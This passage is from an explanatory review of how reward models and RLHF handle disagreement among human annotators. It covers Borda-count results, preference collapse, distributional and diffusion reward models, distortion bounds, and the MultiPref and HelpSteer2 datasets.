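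The paper demonstrates the problem by simulating two groups with opposite preferences about five features of an answer. A single Bradley-Terry model gave every feature a weight close to zero because the groups' preferences cancelled out. Its predictions of the pooled choices had a mean squared error of 0.008, a typical error of about 9 percentage points. For choices within each group, the mean squared error was 0.06 to 0.07, or about 25 percentage points. A developer who checked only the pooled error would think the model was working well.

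The simulation assumed sharply opposed groups, so it does not show that real annotators form such groups. The gap between the two errors also shrank as the groups became more alike. The paper proposes that researchers who claim to represent several groups should report the groups' sizes, the estimated preferences within each, how much the data leave undetermined, and how far the results depend on the assumed mix of groups. Having each annotator's individual labels would also help.

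### One peak or several

Persistent disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that annotators fall into camps. Suppose half of them choose A 79% of the time and the other half 21%. About one-third of the disagreement is then persistent. The share is about the same if people's tendencies are spread evenly from never choosing A to always choosing it. Asking everyone twice can't distinguish these cases, although only the first has two camps. Asking more than twice would show more about how the tendencies are distributed.

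The little evidence in these datasets suggests that ratings have single peaks. Li and colleagues describe the PluriHarms ratings as "heavily uni-modal", but they mention this to explain their choice of error measure and do not say that it holds for each prompt. If half of the annotators rated one prompt 20 and half rated it 80, the two peaks could disappear when those ratings were combined with ratings of 149 other prompts.

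PRISM offers a clearer example in a single question, which asked participants before their conversations how important it was that a language model be aligned with their values. Kirk and colleagues report that the answers were almost normally distributed, with a mean of 54 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a standard deviation of 26. People disagreed widely, but the distribution had one peak near the middle. However, a question about how much values matter may divide people less than a question about abortion.

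A direct test would fit mixture models to the ratings of each item, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did in 2019 for judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. A mixture model describes the ratings as a combination of bell curves. If two curves predict new ratings clearly better than one, the raters may fall into two groups with different opinions. But a lopsided distribution with one peak can also need two curves to fit it well, and people who use only the ends of a slider can create peaks at 0 and 100. The 100 ratings per prompt in PluriHarms would be enough to look for large clusters, but not to separate a group of five from a few stray ratings.

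### One shared truth or several

Where annotators judge each other's labels, the pattern of approval can help show whether they are aiming at the same answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method from survey research for this purpose. When there is one true answer, they separate three sources of error in labels:

- The item may be difficult or ambiguous for everyone.
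- An annotator may have a lasting tendency, such as being too strict.
- An annotator may be tired or distracted at the time.

If several answers can be true, the same three problems remain, but annotators may also hold different, stable views about the right label, and those differences are not errors.

To find out which description fits a dataset better, the researchers model the chance that one annotator will accept another's label. They estimate how much this chance varies with the item, the person who chose the label, the person judging it and the particular pair. If there is one shared truth, the item should matter most, because everyone struggles with the same cases. If there are several truths, differences between people should matter more, and some pairs of annotators should regularly accept each other's labels while rejecting other people's.

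Chew and colleagues tested this on the inference dataset from the 2025 contest, using a second round that the contest left out. Two months after the first round, the four annotators judged all the labels and their written explanations without being told whose they were. A typical label had about a 90% chance of acceptance. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between pairings and only 0.02 between the people who had chosen the labels.

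The researchers conclude that several individual truths describe the data better than one shared truth, but their evidence is mixed. The four judges differed most in how readily they accepted labels, which could reflect strictness rather than different views of the answer. Items varied far more than pairings, as we would expect if there were one shared truth. The 16 pairings also include each annotator judging their own labels, so some of the apparent agreement between like-minded people may be people agreeing with themselves.

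A separate analysis gives better support for the idea that annotators hold stable views. When the researchers counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus, the odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others, although they identified ambiguity partly from the labels themselves. But the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items when a label counted as wrong only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. Annotators were at least as willing to stand by their answers where others disagreed, which would be surprising if they had been guessing.

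Chew and colleagues caution that a stable pattern of agreement does not prove that several answers are valid. Two annotators may keep accepting each other's labels because they received the same training, or because both judge whether one text implies another by how many words the texts share.

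## Helpfulness and harmlessness labels pooled in one reward model

Annotators can also disagree because they are following different instructions. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, combines comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers with comparisons in which they chose the more harmful. When a reward model is trained on both sets, the data doesn't include which instruction the annotator was following. Omitting the annotator's identity creates the same problem, so the same mathematics applies to annotators with conflicting views.

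### Two sets of instructions

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held written conversations with a language model and chose between two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. The workers decided for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. They made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

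Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, since a refusal is usually harmless but rarely helpful. Reward models that Bai and colleagues trained mainly on one criterion did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture of both did better than these results would suggest, because they learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found that a reward model can usually infer from the prompt which criterion applies, because most prompts in the harmlessness data try to elicit harm, while most in the helpfulness data are innocent. Pooling two criteria therefore does little damage as long as something in the input shows which one applies.

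### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not part of the reward model's input. It can be the criterion the annotator applies, the annotator's identity, a fact that only the annotator knows, or a lapse of attention. They write the value of answer *a* as u(a, z), where *z* is the hidden context. A person in context *z* picks the answer with the higher value, so p(a, b), the share of comparisons that *a* wins against *b*, is the share of contexts in which *a* has the higher value.

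Suppose one answer explains how to pick a lock and another refuses. If 90% of annotators judging helpfulness choose the explanation and 95% of those judging harmlessness choose the refusal, pooling equal numbers of labels from each group gives the explanation 47.5% of the votes. The reward model would score the two answers almost equally, although each group strongly preferred a different one.

The concept is broad enough to include errors. A careless click and a firm conviction both count as hidden context.

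### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against all the answers in the set:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b)$$

Here |𝒜| is the number of answers, and an answer compared with itself counts as half a win. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

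The proof starts from the best-fitting scores. At the best fit, a small change to any one score cannot improve the predictions, and for the Bradley-Terry model this means that each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{c\in\mathcal A}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c\in\mathcal A}p(a,c)=|\mathcal A|\cdot BC(a),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If we replace r_a on the left with a variable *t*, the sum becomes an increasing function of *t*. This function is the same for every answer because the sum always runs over the whole set. So an answer with a higher Borda count has a higher score, and vice versa.

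Ranking by Borda count can differ both from majority rule and from ranking by average value. In an example from the paper's appendix, people fall into three groups and value three answers as follows:

| Answer | Value to 60% | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

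Answer A has the highest average value and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but B gets the highest score because it beats C by 90% to 10%. B's fitted score is about 0.15 higher than A's, which implies that 54% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failing of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

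This failing helps the minority here, because the 40% who get nothing from A prefer B. The majority wins when there are only two answers to compare, but with three or more, a pooled reward can score an answer that most people find acceptable higher than the majority's favourite.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile across people's rankings of all the answers. Someone's favourite therefore gets the same credit whether it is slightly better than the rest or vital to them. They point out that giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because a system could end up catering to the people with the most extreme views.

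### Reasons to misreport

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, for a total of 1.6. B's total is 1.4. But if the 40% pretended to prefer C to A, A's total would fall to 1.2 and B would come first.

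The larger group can respond by also misreporting its preferences, pretending to prefer C to B. The totals are then 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so A wins again. Feffer and colleagues found that the majority has the same advantage when groups misreport preference vectors.

Annotators who misreport their preferences are more likely to sway the result when a project depends on few people. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of Bai and colleagues' data.

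*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proposal for Median-of-MLEs, a learning method that leaves annotators little to gain from manipulating their comparisons. A median may protect minorities less well than it protects against lying, as in the two-group model of the Moral Machine.

### An answer that 20% of users badly need

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the loss of strong preferences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. A company trains it on customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students.

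The paper's example doesn't include values for the two answers, so suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point if the answer includes aid information, while the other 20% are low-income students who gain 20 points. Including the information then gains users 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points on average. In comparisons, however, 80% of users choose the answer without it, so the best-fitting reward puts that answer ahead by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The lead would still be ln 4 if the low-income students gained 2,000 points.

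Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by their average value to users from comparisons alone. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. Answer B might be worth 3 to half of users and −1 to the rest, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest. In both cases, half of users prefer each answer, but B's average value is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

The researchers also note that the ranking does match average values when people's departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. Mild differences in taste might come close to meeting this condition. It fails in the college example because the answer with aid information matters far more to one group than to the other.

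### From a four-to-one reward to a million-to-one policy

The reward's lead of ln 4 still records that users split 80% to 20%. What reinforcement learning does to that split depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best policy is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

where π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the odds of leaving out the aid information become 4^(1/β) to one:

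| β | Odds of leaving out aid information | Share of answers that include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.0001% |

As with the earlier 6-to-4 split, the policy matches the users' proportions only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it almost never gives the aid information.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for when a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. An appendix describes a case much like the last row, in which β is 0.1 and the reward model assigns one answer more than a 70% chance of being preferred. The trained model then gives that answer more than 99% of the time.

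Their main explanation, however, is that training multiplies the starting model's odds by the reward's odds, so a lopsided starting model distorts the result even when β is 1 and the reward is perfect. If the college chatbot included aid information in 1% of its answers before training, the odds against including it after training would be 99 × 4, or 396 to one. If it had included the information in 90% of answers, it would still do so in 69% after training.

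Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsidedness in two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, using the HH-RLHF data. For random pairs of answers, the starting models usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length contributes, since each extra word makes an exact text less probable.

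This is weak evidence that opinions collapse. A model can give one 200-word answer almost no probability and still often express the same view in other words. The formula also describes the best possible policy, and developers may stop training before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues add that a value of β other than 1 might help correct a reward model's scores when they are inaccurate.

Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes the best policy match the reward model's preference proportions. The first version often produced gibberish, so they applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. With β = 1, this reduced the gap (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between Llama-2-7B's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. However, the entropy of the output, a measure of its diversity, fell from 1.05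 to 0.79, even though the method is meant to preserve variety.

Even perfect matching would not solve the college problem, because the chatbot would give aid information in a random 20% of its answers. Low-income students would miss it four times out of five, and most of the answers that included it would go to high-income students.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. One version gives each answer a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that *a* beats *b* is then

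$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose answer *a*'s mean is 1 higher than *b*'s. If both standard deviations are 0.5, *a* wins 92% of the time, but if *a*'s standard deviation is 3, it wins only 63%. A divisive answer therefore loses surprisingly often to weaker rivals and beats stronger ones surprisingly often, and the model learns a large σ from that pattern. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values.

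The researchers calculate r² to measure hidden context across a dataset. It is the share of the total variation in value that comes from differences between the answers. They attribute the remaining share, 1 − r², to hidden context.

This test used an altered version of HH-RLHF, because the prompts revealed whether annotators had judged a comparison on helpfulness or harmlessness. The language model GPT-3.5 relabeled a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

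| Labels used for training | r², bell-curve version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the pooled labels, so the method detected the conflict without any information about the criteria. But the values are only useful for comparing datasets under the same version, because an r² of 0.53 came from two pooled criteria in the bell-curve version and from a single criterion in the categorical one. The test also provides little evidence about the original dataset, since the researchers had deliberately hidden the criterion.

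Pooling also made ordinary reward models somewhat worse at judging helpfulness. A model trained only on helpfulness labels agreed with human annotators on 72.6% of test comparisons. Agreement was 68.2% for a model trained on both kinds of labels and 49.5%, about the same as guessing, for a model trained only on harmlessness labels.

The method does not test whether annotators form separate camps. The bell-curve version always predicts a single peak. The categorical version can predict two, but r² does not measure the number of peaks. Both versions also treat the values of two competing answers as independent, even though the same person judges both. Later distributional reward models apply the idea to annotators who disagree under the same instructions.

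Once a model predicts a spread of scores, a developer can avoid answers that might be very bad in some contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this caution made reward models less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around safety training. Its effect on minorities is harder to predict. Caution favours including aid information if the model learns that omitting it is disastrous for some students, but favours leaving it out if the model learns that it is very valuable to some and a nuisance to most.

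### Average utility and distortion

The college example assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. If people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak, their choices carry some information about how much they care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses how useful that information is.

They assume that each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model. Someone who gets utility u(a) from one answer and u(b) from another chooses the first with probability σ(γ(u(a) − u(b))). The larger γ is, the more reliably people choose the better answer. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight above.)

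A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 means the method always produces a policy with the best achievable average utility, and a distortion of 5 means it can produce one with only a fifth of that utility.

The college example fits this scale if aid information is worth 1 to low-income students and the answer without it is worth 0.05 to high-income students, with every other value 0. The average utilities are 0.2 with aid information and 0.04 without, so always leaving it out costs a factor of 5. How often users choose the answer without it depends on γ:

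| γ | High-income students who choose it | All users who choose it | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 45% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 62% | 50% | 5 |
| 20 | 73% | 58% | 10 |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | No limit |

When γ is 5, high-income students choose almost at random, and the answer with aid information wins overall. At 10 the vote is almost tied, although one answer is worth five times as much as the other. Gölz and colleagues use a similar tie to prove their lower bound. If one valuable answer is hidden among many poor ones and they all win half of their comparisons, no method can find it except by luck. With one comparison per person, no method can therefore guarantee a distortion below

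$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}$$

when there are many answers. This is close to γ/2 unless γ is small.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It treats training as a game between two policies instead of using a reward model. Each policy gives an answer, and the policy wins if a randomly chosen user prefers its answer. The method looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other. That policy often has to mix several answers, because there may be no single answer that beats all the rest.

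Without a constraint keeping the policy close to the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at least about γ for large γ, which is twice the best possible, and at most on the order of γ². With such a constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially with γ.

The exponential case needs an unusual set-up. Gölz and colleagues imagine three answers, one of which appears in most of the comparisons but hardly ever in the starting model's output. The scores of the other two then depend mainly on how often annotators prefer them to an answer that the trained model will almost never give. The worse of the two can get the higher score, and RLHF will then train the model to choose it.

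Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in a 2026 follow-up, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, that this mismatch is the cause. When the answers in the comparisons are distributed like the starting model's output, a version of RLHF with capped rewards has a distortion proportional to γ, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In a summary of the paper, they conclude that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users differ. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers are closer to this favourable case than those who reuse an old dataset from other models.

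### Guarantees for groups

Distortion is based on average utility, so a policy can have low distortion and still serve a minority badly. Suppose answer A has a utility of 0.5 for 90% of people and 0 for the rest, while answer B has a utility of 0.44 for everyone. A has the higher average, at 0.45, so a policy that always gives A has a distortion of 1, the best possible, even though a tenth of people get nothing from it.

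Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population but not the groups within it. Their alternative gives different answers to different groups, which can overlap. It keeps a set of answer probabilities for each group, combines the sets for all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's comparison. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion bound that Nash learning gives the population, measured against the best fixed policy for that group.

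They tested this by simulating one training comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group got roughly 78% of the utility of its best fixed policy under Nash learning (an average distortion of 1.28) and 93% under the new method (1.08). Coffee probably divides people less sharply than politics or religion, so the gap could be larger elsewhere.

In the college example, a chatbot that knew each student's income group could give everyone the answer they prefer. The average utility would be 0.24, compared with 0.2 from always including aid information. But the developer has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones a user belongs to, during training and afterwards. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about ten times as much total data as for one that makes up 10%. The guarantee is also an average within each group,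 so it can hide a smaller minority inside the group, as the population average does. MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method, aims instead to raise the reward of the worst-off group.

A system that knows nothing about its users can offer several answers and let them choose. Cai and Zheng (2026) show in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that this doesn't necessarily help after ordinary training, because RLHF and Nash learning can both settle on a single answer that the majority prefers. If there are only two answers and users split 80% to 20% between them, Nash learning always gives the majority's choice, so five samples from the trained model would all be the same.

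Cai and Zheng therefore train the model for a game in which one answer competes against *k* others at once. The resulting policy varies its answers enough that, whatever the rival answer, a random user has at least a k/(k + 1) chance of liking one of the policy's *k* answers as much, or 83% for five answers. If the policy never gave an answer that 20% of users liked best, that answer would beat it for all of those users, and its success rate could not exceed 80%. The policy must therefore give such an answer sometimes, though any one set of five might lack it. Users also have to read all five answers, unless the developer adds a second model to predict which one each user would choose.

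## Reward models and divided annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Annotators who follow the same instructions still disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined how often this happens, why, and whether reward models can distinguish pairs of answers that divide annotators from pairs on which they agree. They used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and released each annotator's judgments. Earlier releases had included only combined labels. A minority here means whoever preferred the less popular answer to a particular prompt.

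### How often annotators split

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Annotators in total | 189 | About 1,000 |
| What annotators did | Chose the better answer or a tie | Rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 |
| Divided pairs | 39% | 24% |

MultiPref annotators marked whether their preferred answer was slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, the researchers compared each person's two ratings and counted a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. The researchers called a pair divided if annotators preferred different answers, unless all their preferences were slight. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out examples with high disagreement.

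The 39% and 24% include pairs with a single dissenter, who may have made a mistake. If all four annotators shared a preference but each picked the wrong answer 12% of the time, about 40% of pairs would look divided. With three annotators, the figure would be 32%, so MultiPref's higher rate may be partly due to having more annotators per pair. Mistakes are a less likely explanation when one annotator considers one answer significantly better and another annotator considers the other significantly better. This happened in 74 of 500 MultiPref test pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 test pairs (12%).

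### Length, format and unclear prompts

Zhang and colleagues read samples of divided pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt that the answers interpret differently | 20% | 22% |
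| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. The researchers conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve individual preferences or different readings of the prompt.

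The researchers inferred these causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators. If two answers differ greatly in length, a careless click can look like a preference for brevity. A stronger test would check whether answers differ less in length when annotators agree. When three of the researchers coded 50 more pairs from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate (kappa just under 0.6).

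The analysis did not compare social groups. People who like short answers may come from every group, in which case majority labels would override their preference without disadvantaging any particular group. Other causes of disagreement might be linked to social group. For example, readers with less education may prefer less technical answers, and views on refusals may depend on people's values.

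Refusals mattered more in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data. Its annotators also compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but they rarely disagreed about harmlessness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of them gave the same harmlessness judgment 87% of the time.

These separate judgments can help show whether people differ in what they value or in how they see the answers. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applied a rule that prefers an answer only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. The rule disagreed with a person's overall choice more often, by 29 percentage points, when it used another annotator's judgments on the criteria instead of the person's own. Annotators therefore often disagree about which answer is more helpful or truthful, not only about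 how much each quality matters. Some people may also have adjusted their detailed judgments to fit the answer they already preferred.

### Training on the majority or on everyone

Zhang and colleagues tested what reward models learn from divided pairs as follows:

1. They trained a Bradley-Terry model on each pair's majority label.
2. They trained another on every annotator's label, treating each as a separate example.
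3. They sorted new pairs by how well annotators agreed. A pair had an agreed preference if nobody rejected the majority's choice.
4. For each pair, they recorded the probability that the model gave to its own preferred answer winning.

All the models started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table shows the average probabilities.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
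|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Majority called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Divided | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Divided, with significant preferences both ways | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, the majority-trained model gave the winning response as high a probability when annotators were divided as when they agreed. A probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of four to one. In the college example, reinforcement learning could turn those same odds into a million to one.

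Training on every label made the model less confident about all pairs and better calibrated. Across the MultiPref test, it gave the response it preferred an average probability of 0.65, and its choices matched 65% of annotators' labels. The majority-trained model was overconfident, because its average probability was 0.76 but its choices matched only 66% of the labels.

Keeping every vote did not teach the model which pairs were divided, though. It gave pairs that split 3 to 1 or 2 to 2 a probability of 0.66, which is reasonable, but it gave almost the same probability to pairs on which everyone agreed, for which 0.66 is too low. The HelpSteer2 models separated divided pairs from unanimous ones slightly better.

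### Predicting a mean and a variance

The researchers' alternative builds on the bell-curve version of distributional preference learning. If answers A and B have means μ and standard deviations σ, the difference between their scores also follows a bell curve:

$$r_A-r_B\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation ρ allows for the fact that people tend to score similar answers alike. During training, it rises with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs apply to B with the signs reversed. The area under the curve in each range gives the predicted share, p_k, of annotators choosing label *k*. Training then minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence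 from the actual shares, q_k:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The earlier method used only which response won, without ties or the strength of preferences, so it is hard to determine how much preferences vary. If A's lead over B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, A wins 84% of the time, and the same is true if both numbers are 2. But 0.6% of people would significantly prefer B in the first case and 4% in the second, so the strength labels help distinguish the two cases.

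The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a model detects divided pairs. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more likely to be divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small difference between the two responses' scores as a sign of division. For the new model, they also took the predicted spread into account.

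| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over the five ratings | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.648 |

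The ordinary models did no better than guessing. On MultiPref, the new model improved AUROC by 0.16 over the majority-trained model without losing accuracy. On HelpSteer2, it gained 0.10, and a classifier that predicts the share of annotators giving each rating gained about 0.17. These gains are real but modest, since a model with an AUROC of 0.615 still ranks the two pairs in the wrong order about 38.5% of the time.

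### Two camps with the same mean and variance

A mean and a variance record how widely people disagree but not whether they form camps. Suppose 16 people rate each of two answers:

| Answer | Gave 1 | Gave 2 | Gave 3 | Gave 4 | Gave 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broad group | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Two camps | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A mean-and-variance model that fitted both answers perfectly would describe them identically, with a single peak at 3. A developer who wanted to offer the two camps different answers could not tell from the model that the camps exist.

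The five-rating classifier could represent both rows correctly. But Zhang and colleagues measure how divisive an answer is by the predicted probability of ratings of 1 and 5. By that measure, the broad group is more divided than the two camps.

### Diffusion models with several peaks

Wang and colleagues built a reward model that can predict a distribution of scores of any shape. It uses diffusion, a technique used in many image generators that turns random noise into a plausible result in small steps. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model processes the prompt and answer, and a much smaller network turns noise into a set of scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sets of scores, which may form one cluster or several. The researchers train the smaller network by adding noise to known scores and having it predict the added noise.

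They first looked for clusters in the human data. In HelpSteer2, 28% of answers had helpfulness ratings in separated clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings. But with only three to five ratings per answer, gaps often appear by chance. The broad group in the table above has one peak, yet the ratings of three people drawn from it would have a gap in the middle 32% of the time. The 28% figure is therefore weak evidence that opinion has several peaks.

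The diffusion model predicted helpfulness distributions closer to the human ratings than simple baselines did. Its average Wasserstein distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the diffusion model also had the lower Wasserstein distance, but the baseline was slightly closer on two other measures. The baselines did not include a mean-and-variance model or a classifier fitted to each answer, so the test does not show that allowing several peaks helped.

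The model predicted helpfulness distributions with several peaks for 63% of answers that had both low and high human ratings, and for 38% of answers whose ratings were all within one point of each other. Some answers in the second group may have divided people who did not rate them, but many are probably false alarms. The presence of several peaks has an AUROC of about 0.59 as a yes-or-no test for ratings at least two points apart. This is lower than the HelpSteer2 classifier's 0.648, although that classifier had the different task of judging pairs.

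The diffusion model averaged 66.2 across six standard reward-model tests, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model with the same training data and underlying language model. The strongest single-score model in the comparison reached 76.9. Wang and colleagues also used the diffusion model to train a chatbot, which did slightly better on two benchmarks than chatbots trained with ordinary reward models. However, their standard method averages the sampled scores into one number, so the reward used in reinforcement learning no longer shows the split between camps.

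The full distribution is more useful when the system can leave some cases undecided. Setting aside the 30% of cases in which the model's predictions were least certain raised its accuracy on the rest by 5 to 7 points on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer could send the uncertain cases to human reviewers.

### AI judges that pick a winner

Developers often use a language model instead of human annotators to choose the better answer. Zhang and colleagues found that these AI judges picked a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed, even though the judges could declare a tie. When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%.

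This can penalise a chatbot designed for users who disagree. The researchers used their classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. On 21 of these, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge always preferred compliance. Chatbots that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous prompt lost five out of six times. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, which would end the penalty but leave chatbots untested on the requests that divide people most.

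A model that picks a winner might still be able to predict that people would disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* by asking models what share of annotators would choose each label. On a random sample from HelpSteer2, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was only 0.23.

They also selected 200 HelpSteer2 pairs on which annotators were almost evenly split. The best language model's predicted shares were off by 18 percentage points on average. Small models trained on human labels were off by 9 to 11 points, but with at most five annotators per pair, a model that always answered "50%" would be off by no more than about 10. On the random sample, the small models' predictions had almost no correlation with actual disagreement, while on hate speech the correlation reached 0.55.

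Models trained to reason on tasks with checkable answers did worse than comparable chatbots in 82% of comparisons on items that sharply divided annotators. In the 40 examples Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chatbots considered people's different backgrounds. Asking ordinary chatbots to reason step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself may not be the problem.

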